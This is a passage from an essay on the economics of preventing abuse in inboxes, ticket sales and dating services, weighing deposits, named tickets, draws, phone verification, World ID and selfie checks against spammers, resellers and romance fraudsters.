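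**Inbox.** The owner of an inbox doesn't need to count anyone and already knows most of the people who write. Those people can get through free, and strangers can put down a deposit. With a deposit of 20 cents, a spammer who sent a million messages would lose up to $200,000, while an honest person who wrote to ten strangers would risk $2. The deposit won't stop a fraudster who earns $1,000 from one message in a thousand, because that averages $1 a message. It also stops a student with no way to pay from writing to a professor. If a politician's staff count letters for and against a bill, the inbox is a consultation and needs the same check as any other consultation.

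**Ticket sale.** If a $100 ticket resells for $180 and each account can buy two, an account is worth $160 to a reseller. Even if each account required a $30 World ID, the reseller would still make $130. Raising the cost of entry is therefore very unlikely to deter resellers, but the organiser can remove the profit by printing the buyer's name on each ticket, checking it at the door and taking back unwanted tickets at face value. A draw with one entry per person also removes the advantage of speed. The organiser need not exclude a fan's AI assistant, since it can submit only that fan's entry. joost.blog's *Block the abuse, not the future* makes a similar case for websites generally, on the grounds that anti-AI CAPTCHAs also stop real customers and their assistants. A reseller can still pay people to enter the draw, though those people would also have to turn up at the door. Checking names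 means longer queues for everyone.

**Dating service.** Phone verification offers very little protection. Verifying an account on Grindr, an app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, costs an average of 8 cents, and Tinder is among the platforms with the largest stocks of fake accounts for sale, according to the University of Cambridge. If one fake profile in a thousand persuaded somebody to send $2,000, each profile would be worth $2 on average, far more than the 8 cents for verification.

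Tinder uses World ID and, Shopifreaks reports, is extending the check from Japan to the US. A personhood credential such as World ID doesn't on its own show that a member is the person in the photographs. Comparing a live selfie with the profile pictures gives better evidence of that, but it also gives a company face data from people whose membership may reveal their sexuality, so the service should delete the selfie after the comparison. The service still has to watch for fraud afterwards, because a member can pass the face check honestly and then let an agent write all their messages.
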